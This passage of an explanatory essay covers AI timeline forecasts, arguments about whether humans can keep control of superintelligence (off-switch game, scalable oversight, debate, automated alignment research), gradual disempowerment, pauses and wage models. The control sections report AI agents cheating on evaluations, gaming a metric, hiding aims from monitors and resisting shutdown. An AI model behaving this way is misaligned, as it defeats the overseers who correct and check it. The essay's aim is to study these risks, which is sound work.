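Even more of them, 26%, thought recursive self-improvement already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. The poll defined it as a loop that continues with little human involvement, but some researchers may have counted what Claude already does at Anthropic. The poll was too small to represent the whole field, but the researchers who answered disagreed about whether the loop had already started.

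### What counts as human level?

Most forecasts are about when AI will reach human level, and their dates differ by decades. AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, based on answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the forecast dates from that survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI. The Metaculus dates below are forecasts as of July 2026.

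| Forecast | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test and tests of language and mathematics, and learns a classic Atari game | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder conversation test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a complicated model car | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
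| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2098 |

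The two AI Impacts dates show how much wording matters. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. In the 2023 survey the gap was 69 years. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to different kinds of people answering them. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture a particular surgeon or judge, but nobody has established the reason.

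Different definitions don't explain all of the spread, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is easier to meet than AI Impacts' standard for tasks, because it excludes physical work and AI can meet it while failing at a tenth of the tasks and costing more than a person. Yet the institute's experts gave a date eight years later, even though they answered more than a year after AI Impacts' participants.

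The gap is larger than it looks, because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance that AGI arrives by 2065. From these figures, their even-odds date without the assumption would be roughly 2057. Part of the gap may exist because the experts had to predict when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and some panellists might take years to be convinced.

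Survey forecasts also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each participant in AI Impacts' surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. If three people's dates were 2030, 2040 and 2100, for example, the median would be 2040 but the average would be 2057.

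The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects some of the fastest progress. It updated its forecast after METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. The milestones involved include AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do all digital tasks. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he disagrees with the AI Futures Project, whose estimate is evidently higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* tentatively extrapolates that AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

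AI that could automate AI research might still be unable to do a lawyer's job, let alone a plumber's. So someone could consistently expect automated AI research in 2027 and automation of every occupation decades later, but only if they believed that automated research would be slow to produce those other abilities. Mowshowitz doesn't believe this, and thinks AI might reach both milestones in 2027. That would be a much quicker transition than most of AI Impacts' participants expected.

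### How earlier forecasts turned out

Early forecasts of human-level AI were far too optimistic. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

In the last decade, researchers seem mostly to have made the opposite mistake and underestimated the pace of AI progress. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2059. It then moved to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and to 2042 in the following survey. If researchers had properly accounted for the evidence, the date should have moved later about as often as it moved earlier. Three moves in the same direction could be chance, but they suggest that researchers had been making this mistake.

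Their forecasts for specific achievements shifted even more. In 2016 researchers expected AI to be able to write a New York Times bestseller by 2049. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that in the 2023 survey they expected this before 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software tasks that any AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to what both groups expected by the end of the year.

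The median expert also gave even odds of AI reaching an eight-hour horizon at the same success rate by 2030. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so this forecast implied that the horizon would take at least a year and a half to double. METR's 50% horizon had doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the experts were apparently expecting a sharp slowdown. The first new result did not fit that expectation.

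This is a reason to suspect that their AGI date is also too late, but not a strong one, because AI could master METR's software tasks years before it could do the work of a good manager or nurse. On average, the experts on the panel gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would have an impact comparable to the rise of humans, the highest level on the scale and two levels above electricity.

Some forecasters who expect the fastest progress have also changed their minds abruptly. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that AI would progress fairly continuously, said after METR's report that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz agrees that people should expect faster progress than they did, but worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thinks they could have learned most of what was in the report months earlier from Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right,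 much of the recent change in forecasts is a delayed reaction to old evidence.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and 10% replied to the next survey. In 2023, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. It is unclear whether this makes the forecast dates earlier or later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. But AI Impacts finds participants through their publications, and the leading companies now publish less of their research, so the people who expect the fastest progress are probably underrepresented.

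Company employees have an interest in predicting rapid progress, since such predictions help their employers raise money and may make their own shares more valuable. Sceptics among Field and colleagues' interviewees made this point about investors. Asked about marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited people to be suspicious because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Academics have interests too, and one of the company researchers suggested that fear of losing funding leads them to avoid the subject.

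But employees also see unreleased models and internal results, so ignoring them would discard some of the best available information. Outsiders may have even less information in future. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the AI systems with advanced programming or research abilities for their own use. Outside forecasters would then be judging the speed of the loop from systems older or weaker than those used in it.

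## Whether humans could keep control

Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. That works only if people can tell when to cut the power and the machines don't stop them. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, have given the best-known reasons to doubt both conditions.

### Why a capable machine might resist

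Bostrom made the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) and Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal.
2. Developers don't know how to give a machine exactly the goals they intend.
3. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping that goal and acquiring resources.
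4. So a machine far more capable than people, with a goal different from theirs, would have reason to resist correction and would probably succeed.

Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch, even though it doesn't fear death.

The claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently is modest. It means only that being intelligent won't by itself give a superintelligence good goals, and it doesn't predict that a superintelligence will want something strange. The claim about developers has become easier to defend. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes a series of incidents that year, involving all the leading AI companies, in which people temporarily lost control of AI agents.

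The argument that a machine will try to stay switched on applies only to agents that plan over long periods, know they can be switched off and can act to prevent it. A chess program will sacrifice any piece to win but does nothing to keep its computer plugged in, because its goal and its options cover only the board. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise treats power-seeking as conditional on a system's objective and the constraints on it. Unfortunately, companies have good reason to build long-term planning agents, because an agent that can work unsupervised for weeks is more useful than one that can't.

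Russell thinks a machine would accept correction if it were unsure what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2017) worked out the reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a machine's plan is equally likely to be worth 60 or -40 to people. Going ahead is worth 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets someone who knows the plan's true value decide, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so letting that person decide is worth 30 on average.

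A machine's reason to let a person veto its plans depends on how well that person judges them. If people choose wrongly 20% of the time, waiting for their decision is worth 20, compared with 10 for going ahead without asking. If they choose wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is also worth 10, so the machine gains nothing by asking. A machine that shared our interests would therefore have less reason to let us veto its plans as they became harder for us to follow. Nobody knows how to make today's neural networks uncertain in this way about what people want.

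The last step in the argument is from an AI being more capable than people to its gaining control over them. Russell compares our position with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what people decide. But people control the fate of gorillas with roads, rifles and laws, and a newly trained AI system has none of these. Sienicki and Sienicki include capability, access to outside systems, an ability to persist and weak safeguards among the conditions for an autonomous catastrophe. A superintelligence on an isolated computer would meet few of them. But people would have little use for it there, and each connection that made it more useful would also give it more ways to act.

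Opinions about the overall risk vary enormously. Paul Christiano, now a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave his estimate in lectures that Wiblin (2026) introduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He thinks the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and he hopes the real odds are much lower. He also says that no model or past record supports any particular number. His estimate shows that a well-informed person takes the argument seriously, but it isn't independent evidence for the argument's steps.

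### What the uncomputability proof shows

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, offer a mathematical reason for pessimism. They prove that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people:

1. Suppose such a checker existed.
2. Take any program at all, and write a second program that first simulates it harmlessly and then, if the simulation ever finishes, does something harmful.
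3. The second program harms people exactly when the original program finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, so the checker can't exist.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. The same reasoning shows that no checker can decide for every program whether it will ever print "hello", yet programmers can still be certain that a particular calculator program never will. The proof rules out a method that works for every program, but people only need one that works for the systems they intend to run.

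A checker could also answer "don't know", and operators could refuse to run anything it hadn't cleared. This would block many safe programs but let no harmful ones through. Engineers have taken a similar approach with the safety software for some driverless metro trains, writing it so that they could prove it follows its rules. A large neural network, by contrast, consists of billions of numbers that no one chose individually, and nobody can write down a full definition of harm for a checker to use. These practical difficulties would remain even if the halting problem had a solution.

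### Weak judges and strong systems

Without a proof, people have to judge what an AI system does. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people or weaker systems judge the work of more capable ones. No superintelligence exists to test these methods on, so researchers usually have a weak AI system stand in for people and a stronger one for the superintelligence.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. Many of the answers were wrong, but GPT-4 did better than the weaker model rather than copying all its mistakes. When the training also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers where they differed from the weaker model's, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

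This is probably because a strong model can already do the task, and the weak labels only have to indicate which task people want done. A teacher who misspells some words can still make it clear that the lesson is about spelling. But results were much worse on the data used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer. There, simple training recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability. Preferences are closer to what people would need to pass on to a superintelligence. A future model might also copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's, because it will have been trained on so much human writing.

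The agents that Anthropic later set to work on this problem recovered almost the whole performance gap between two small models on chat tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the second best made coding performance worse. One agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. This raised the score without showing how to supervise a model. Anthropic disqualified the method, which was possible because people could still understand what the agent had done.

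Another approach is debate, in which two strong systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that exposing a lie takes less ability than inventing one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges got 88% right after a debate and 60% without help, while weaker AI judges got 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote passages that the judges knew to be genuine, which made lies easier to expose. Two systems arguing over a new theory in physics might have nothing comparable to quote.

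*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate also gives a weak judge better labels for training a stronger model. In a related method, AI systems criticise work to help people check it. The paper notes that these critics help people find flaws but also invent some.

Control over a superintelligence depends most on how well oversight works as the gap in ability widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) used Elo ratings to measure this, studying a chain in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the overseers succeeded 51.7% of the time in debates, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about spotting liars), 10.0% at finding a hidden backdoor in code, and 9.4% in a war game. All these rates fell further against stronger systems.

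A chess player 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points, so in two of the four games oversight gave the weaker side hardly any advantage over an ordinary contest. The comparison is loose because general ability isn't the same as skill at one game. Even a 51.7% success rate is far too low if a single failure could be permanent. If each of ten links in a chain works 90% of the time, all ten work together only 35% of the time, so long chains would need extremely reliable links. However, the games are simple, and a real overseer could run many checks or refuse to approve work that it couldn't follow.

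### AI that fixes AI

If people can't supervise a superintelligence directly, AI systems might do more of the work of making their successors safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this with ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering users and giving in to tricks that bypass safety rules. Teams of five Claude agents had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose training methods, test them on small models and see how each one scored.

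A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. For example, if a model behaved well 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores by multiplying them and taking a root, so the agents had to improve results on several tests at once. A method that closed the whole gap on one test and none on another would score zero overall.

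The agents found methods that closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, whereas proposals from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. Averaging explains part of this difference, since Anthropic says Claude's best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts.

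An experiment in which a weaker Claude trained a stronger one is more relevant to superintelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. So a system can improve the measured behaviour of a more capable one, at least when the difference in capability is modest.

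In all these experiments, people had already decided what counted as bad behaviour and how to measure it. The agents didn't have to discover a new kind of failure or decide whether a model that passed every test was hiding something. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests have failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The agents also tried to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 recorded runs. Another Claude model caught these attempts by reading the agents' reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this might not work on future models. Automated researchers could still fix many known faults quickly, leaving people more time for the ones that nobody can yet measure.

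### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control even if every AI system did what its user asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how, arguing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they can't run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse to fire on crowds.

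AI could remove that dependence a little at a time. A ministry has reason to let AI assess benefit claims, since decisions come faster and refusing brings complaints about delays. Once AI does most of the work, officials may no longer know how to do it. The same pressures reinforce each other across society. Firms run by AI would lobby for fewer rules that require a human signature, and a state that taxed those firms would depend less on taxes from its people. It would then have less reason to educate or listen to them. This could happen without any AI system wanting power or being much more intelligent than a person.

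Knowing about a danger isn't always enough to avoid it, which weakens the objection that people with loyal AI advisers would see the danger and refuse to go further. If an adviser warns a shipping company that all shipping companies are delegating too much, the company still loses business if it alone stops. People would need to act together, and good advice might help them do so.

Another objection is that owners and voters can take decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people may keep real decision rights and the means to replace a system. They argue that the loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Institutions could test for this. For example, a hospital could run without its AI scheduling for one day a month and record what staff can no longer do. A growing list would be an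 early warning. The mechanism of disempowerment seems plausible, but there is little evidence of how far it would go, since no society has yet been able to do without most of its people.

### Who would be in control?

Keeping AI obedient would worsen another danger, the concentration of power. A superintelligence that did whatever its owner wanted would give that owner extraordinary power over everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the main challenges of an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on the same interviews as Field and colleagues, reports that concentration of power was among the concerns researchers raised most often.

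*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan and more than twenty co-authors, explains how a small lead might become decisive. Courts, rival companies and foreign armies can check each other only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. The paper cites an estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by four months. That gap is modest now, but if AI made research twelve times as fast, the leader would make four years' worth of progress at today's pace in those four months, before its followers had started to speed up.

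Four years' worth of progress in AI wouldn't bring four years' worth of progress in building factories, satellites or submarines. Whoever led in AI would have to turn that advantage into real power before rivals copied their methods, stole their models or threatened them with existing weapons. Chan and colleagues think the prospect of a decisive lead could itself provoke a pre-emptive attack. Clark (2026) summarises a strategy paper from the research organisation RAND in *Import AI 473*, and lists whether anyone could gain a decisive lead as one of the main unknowns.

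Leaders inside a country could also need fewer accomplices. A coup has always required many people to obey orders, and some of them refuse. If AI systems ran the police databases, the drones and the payroll, a small group might need almost no one else's consent. To prevent this, rules about whom those systems obey would have to exist beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that aligned superintelligence could solve some problems for us, but that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. Once the explosion began, whoever was ahead would have little reason to agree to share power.

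### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this picture. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, but about as slowly, and that people will remain in charge of it. Kapoor later worked on the experiments in which AI agents failed to write publishable research papers.

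They first separate intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people 50,000 years ago but far more power, because of technology and institutions. AI adds to those tools, so AI systems should be compared with people who use AI. A machine might solve puzzles that no unaided person could and still have no more influence than its users allow. They expect, for instance, that AI won't forecast political events much better than trained teams of people can.

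Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three kinds of progress. Researchers discover new methods, companies build products with them, and other people change how they work in order to use the products. The last kind is slow. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to rebuild the factories around them. Hospitals, courts and power grids change even more slowly, because mistakes there can kill people or send them to prison. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that society will have decades to find faults and write rules.

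Narayanan and Kapoor think humans can control AI without one person watching every action and without giving it perfect goals. Engineers already limit what dangerous machines can do. They give a system only the permissions it needs, keep logs, add circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong, and test it in small trials before large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much human work to become supervision of this kind.

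They also doubt that a machine with a badly chosen goal would get the chance to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that turned the planet into paperclips because someone had told it to make them. They argue that a system that took instructions so literally would fail at ordinary tasks, so nobody would trust it with a factory. They also warn that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would create the concentration of power that its critics fear. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

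The reply to the paperclip scenario works against a system that misunderstands what people want. It works less well against one that understands perfectly but has a different goal, since that system could do every task correctly until it had more freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that testing can address. That depends on whether the tests still work on systems that can tell when they are being tested.

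The comparison between AI and people with AI works for now, but it assumes that people keep adding something. For years, people could improve on the play of chess programs, but eventually they added almost nothing. Separating intelligence from power also offers less protection if companies hand over the power themselves. For example, a company might have an AI system run a laboratory's computers, and the system would then control them without having to seize them.

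Their strongest point is that adoption is slow, which is probably true of hospitals. But AI companies can put a new system to work on its successor almost as soon as it exists, without persuading a customer or a regulator. The fastest change could then happen where outsiders see least. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from the companies.

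### How speed changes the problem

Chan and colleagues think that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, although shortages of computing power, slow training runs and other frictions could prevent it. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the group includes OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

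Speed makes control harder because some defences can't keep up with the dangers. An AI system might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, deliver and inject the vaccine. In cybersecurity, defenders might keep up with attackers because both attacks and repairs are software. Safety testing can also fall behind. A company that builds a new AI system every year can finish a three-month test before starting the next system. If it builds one every month, three more will exist by the time the results arrive.

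As research speeds up, people also see less of it. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish between handing over work, review and decisions to AI agents. They find that people still make the major decisions but have already handed over most of the review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, so people read at most about one in a million.

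Most transcripts are presumably harmless, so reading so few need not be a disaster. But if one in 100,000 recorded a serious attempt at sabotage, there would be at least 500 such transcripts a week, and people would see most of them only in an AI system's summary, if at all. Pistillo and colleagues fear that a misaligned agent in this position could pass on its aims to its successors, and that each generation would hide them better.

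*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the problem as an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by making the research harder to follow, or narrow it by providing automated monitors that don't tire. A company that is able to check the research may still choose not to if it is in a hurry.

Chan and colleagues allow that events could be much gentler than they fear. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it did so at everything else, and even a general superintelligence would have to wait for experiments and supply chains. AI could speed up safety research as well. They still want governments to prepare in advance, and suggest that policymakers consider the following:

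- Companies would report how far they have automated their research, how fast their systems are improving and how they oversee them.
- Independent auditors would work inside some of the companies, much as American nuclear regulators post inspectors at power plants.
- Rules could limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period, which a summary of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls a speed limit.
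- Governments would develop ways to verify agreements on the pace of AI and to pause particular research projects in data centres.

Outside auditing is the easiest of these to picture, because METR has already worked inside Anthropic. But because that access was voluntary, Anthropic could keep the most useful evidence out of the published report. A speed limit on AI progress would need reliable measurements, and a company near its limit would have an incentive to make its system do badly on the tests. Still, even a crude limit could force a company to stop and check before a very large jump in capability.

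Chan and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split over "red lines" for AI development but broadly supported transparency. Reporting and audits are also useful whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming, unlike a speed limit, which makes sense only if the danger is real.

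### Can anyone slow down?

In 2026 several companies did stop some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the company also gave up a release planned for October.

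These pauses count against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI accepted a real disadvantage while rivals were close behind. But each company was reacting to problems with its own systems. The pauses also lasted weeks and covered only some of the work, and most of the computing power freed by OpenAI's August restrictions soon went to other models.

Promises to go further have mostly been conditional. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Neither company promised to slow down alone. In February, Anthropic had weakened an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's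 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

That condition is reasonable for one company, but if every company will pause only when it is well ahead, none will pause in a close race. An enforceable rule could change this by requiring them all to stop at once. The American government has so far preferred a voluntary accord, which six technology companies signed in September, and President Trump has said that the country won't be "putting on brakes". The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents, but not to limit the pace of development.

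Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and is one of Chan's co-authors, compares the American approach to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Christiano similarly wants developers to slow down now, partly to gain time to build the security and institutions that would let them stop later. The hardest part to improvise is a way to verify that others have stopped. A company or country that could confirm this about its rivals would risk much less by stopping too, but none of the pauses in 2026 required anyone to prove to a competitor that they had stopped.

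## What would become of human work

People could keep control of AI and still find that nobody wanted to pay them to work. Economists have begun to model this, and their predictions range from wages that rise forever to wages that collapse within about three years. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work machines will never do and how fast they will take over the rest.

### Why automation can raise wages and then cut them

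*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into a huge number of small tasks, some of which need far more computing power than others. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of difficulty, which rises over time. The tasks complement each other, in the way that a restaurant with twice as many cooks but no extra waiters won't serve twice as many meals.

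Automation has two opposite effects on wages. When machines take over some tasks, people are free to do the others, which makes the economy more productive and an hour of human work more valuable. But automation also crowds people into fewer and fewer tasks, which makes an hour of their work less valuable.

Their equations give the following results for an economy in which machines can do ten times as much work as people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output and wages both start at 1.

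| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 70% of the tasks. After that, output still rises, but wages fall because the owners of the machines get more than the whole increase. Once machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks (about 91%), an extra person is worth no more than an extra machine that does the same amount of work. Wages fall more steeply if the tasks complement each other more strongly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, they fall by about 85% as the automated share rises from 83% to 91%.

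An economy can keep labour scarce for longer by building more machines. If its machines could do a hundred times as much work as its people, labour would stay scarce until machines could do 99% of the tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and the accumulation of machines.

### Do human tasks run out?

In the long run, the race depends on whether there is a hardest human task. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

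| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise forever, while output grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink very fast at first, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to rise again around year 9 |

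An endless supply of human tasks doesn't protect wages if machines take them over too fast. With the values in these simulations, wages eventually grow by 2% a year if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, and by 18% if it shrinks by 9%. If the share shrinks by 15% a year, wages grow by only 6%, and if it shrinks by more than 18% a year, they collapse. No country has sustained growth of 18% for long, so the pattern is more believable than the figures. It implies that a quick passage through the human level would be worse for workers than a slow one, even if both ended in the same place.

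A government could respond by holding automation back. In the model, this keeps wages growing where they would otherwise collapse, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

Korinek and Suh also find that wages do worse if the economy needs something that nobody can make more of, such as minerals. When such a resource accounts for a tenth of production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But if AI also speeds up research, a worker who earns no more than a machine can still get richer, because the machine keeps producing more. The model doesn't combine the two effects, so it doesn't show which would be stronger.

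The argument for the scenarios in which tasks run out is that a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. If AI becomes superintelligent, those scenarios seem right for nearly all thinking work. If many tasks still remained for humans, they would have to be mostly physical work that is hard for robots, or work that people refuse to give to machines.

### A job at two dollars an hour

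Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, according to which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can do the bookkeeping a person does in an hour with $2 of computing power. A firm will hire a bookkeeper who asks for $1.90 an hour and turn down one who asks for $2.10. The bookkeeper may be worse than the AI at every task and still get the job, because hiring a person frees computing power for other uses.

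The most a person could earn depends on what the computing power that could do the same work is worth. If chips were so scarce that drug companies would pay $100 for the computing power that does an hour's bookkeeping, a human bookkeeper could earn almost $100 an hour.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds a general model on this idea. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which it can grow without. He concludes that AI will eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People alone may still do some supplementary work, but only for wages below the cost of automating it.

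Even if AI and people specialised at first, people would not keep essential work to themselves, because computing power would keep growing and the number of people wouldn't. The work left to people would hold back the rest of the economy until it became profitable to use chips there too. Restrepo compares this to trade between a large country and a much smaller one, where the large country can make both goods and its costs set the prices at which the small one trades.

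Comparative advantage therefore implies that the bookkeeper can find a job at some wage, as long as computing power is scarce, but not that the wage will cover food and rent. At $2 an hour, an eight-hour day brings in $16. If insurance, equipment and supervision cost the firm $1.50 an hour, it will pay at most 50 cents an hour. A minimum wage of $10 an hour would eliminate the job.

The limit would also fall as AI got cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the prices customers pay for AI have recently fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. If the limit fell only fourfold a year, the rate at which they expect computing costs to fall, it would drop from $2 to 50 cents after one year and to about 3 cents after three.

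This would make the bookkeeper poorer unless other prices fell by a similar proportion. If AI did all the work in the economy and became four times cheaper at all of it, prices would fall about as much as the wage, and 50 cents would buy what $2 bought before. If AI became cheaper at bookkeeping but not at building houses, the bookkeeper could no longer pay the rent.

Restrepo argues that the arrival of AGI can't make workers poorer as a group, because if it did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. He accepts that this argument fails if they have to compete with the AI economy for a scarce resource such as land, although he thinks AI could help expand the supply.

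The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because his comparison starts from an economy with no computing power at all. In the table above, wages under full automation are also no lower than they were without machines, but they are only about a fifth of their peak. Many workers could also be ruined even if workers as a group gain. In his model, people whose wages are high because AI can't yet do one essential part of their job lose that premium once it can.

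How suddenly this happens depends on whether algorithms or chips limit automation. If chips are plentiful, a new algorithm can replace people in a task at once, and their pay may drop suddenly. If the algorithms exist but chips are scarce, firms automate one task at a time and people move gradually to others. An intelligence explosion in software alone might therefore be gentler on workers than expected, since it could produce capable systems faster than anyone could build chips to run them, though those systems might also need very few chips.

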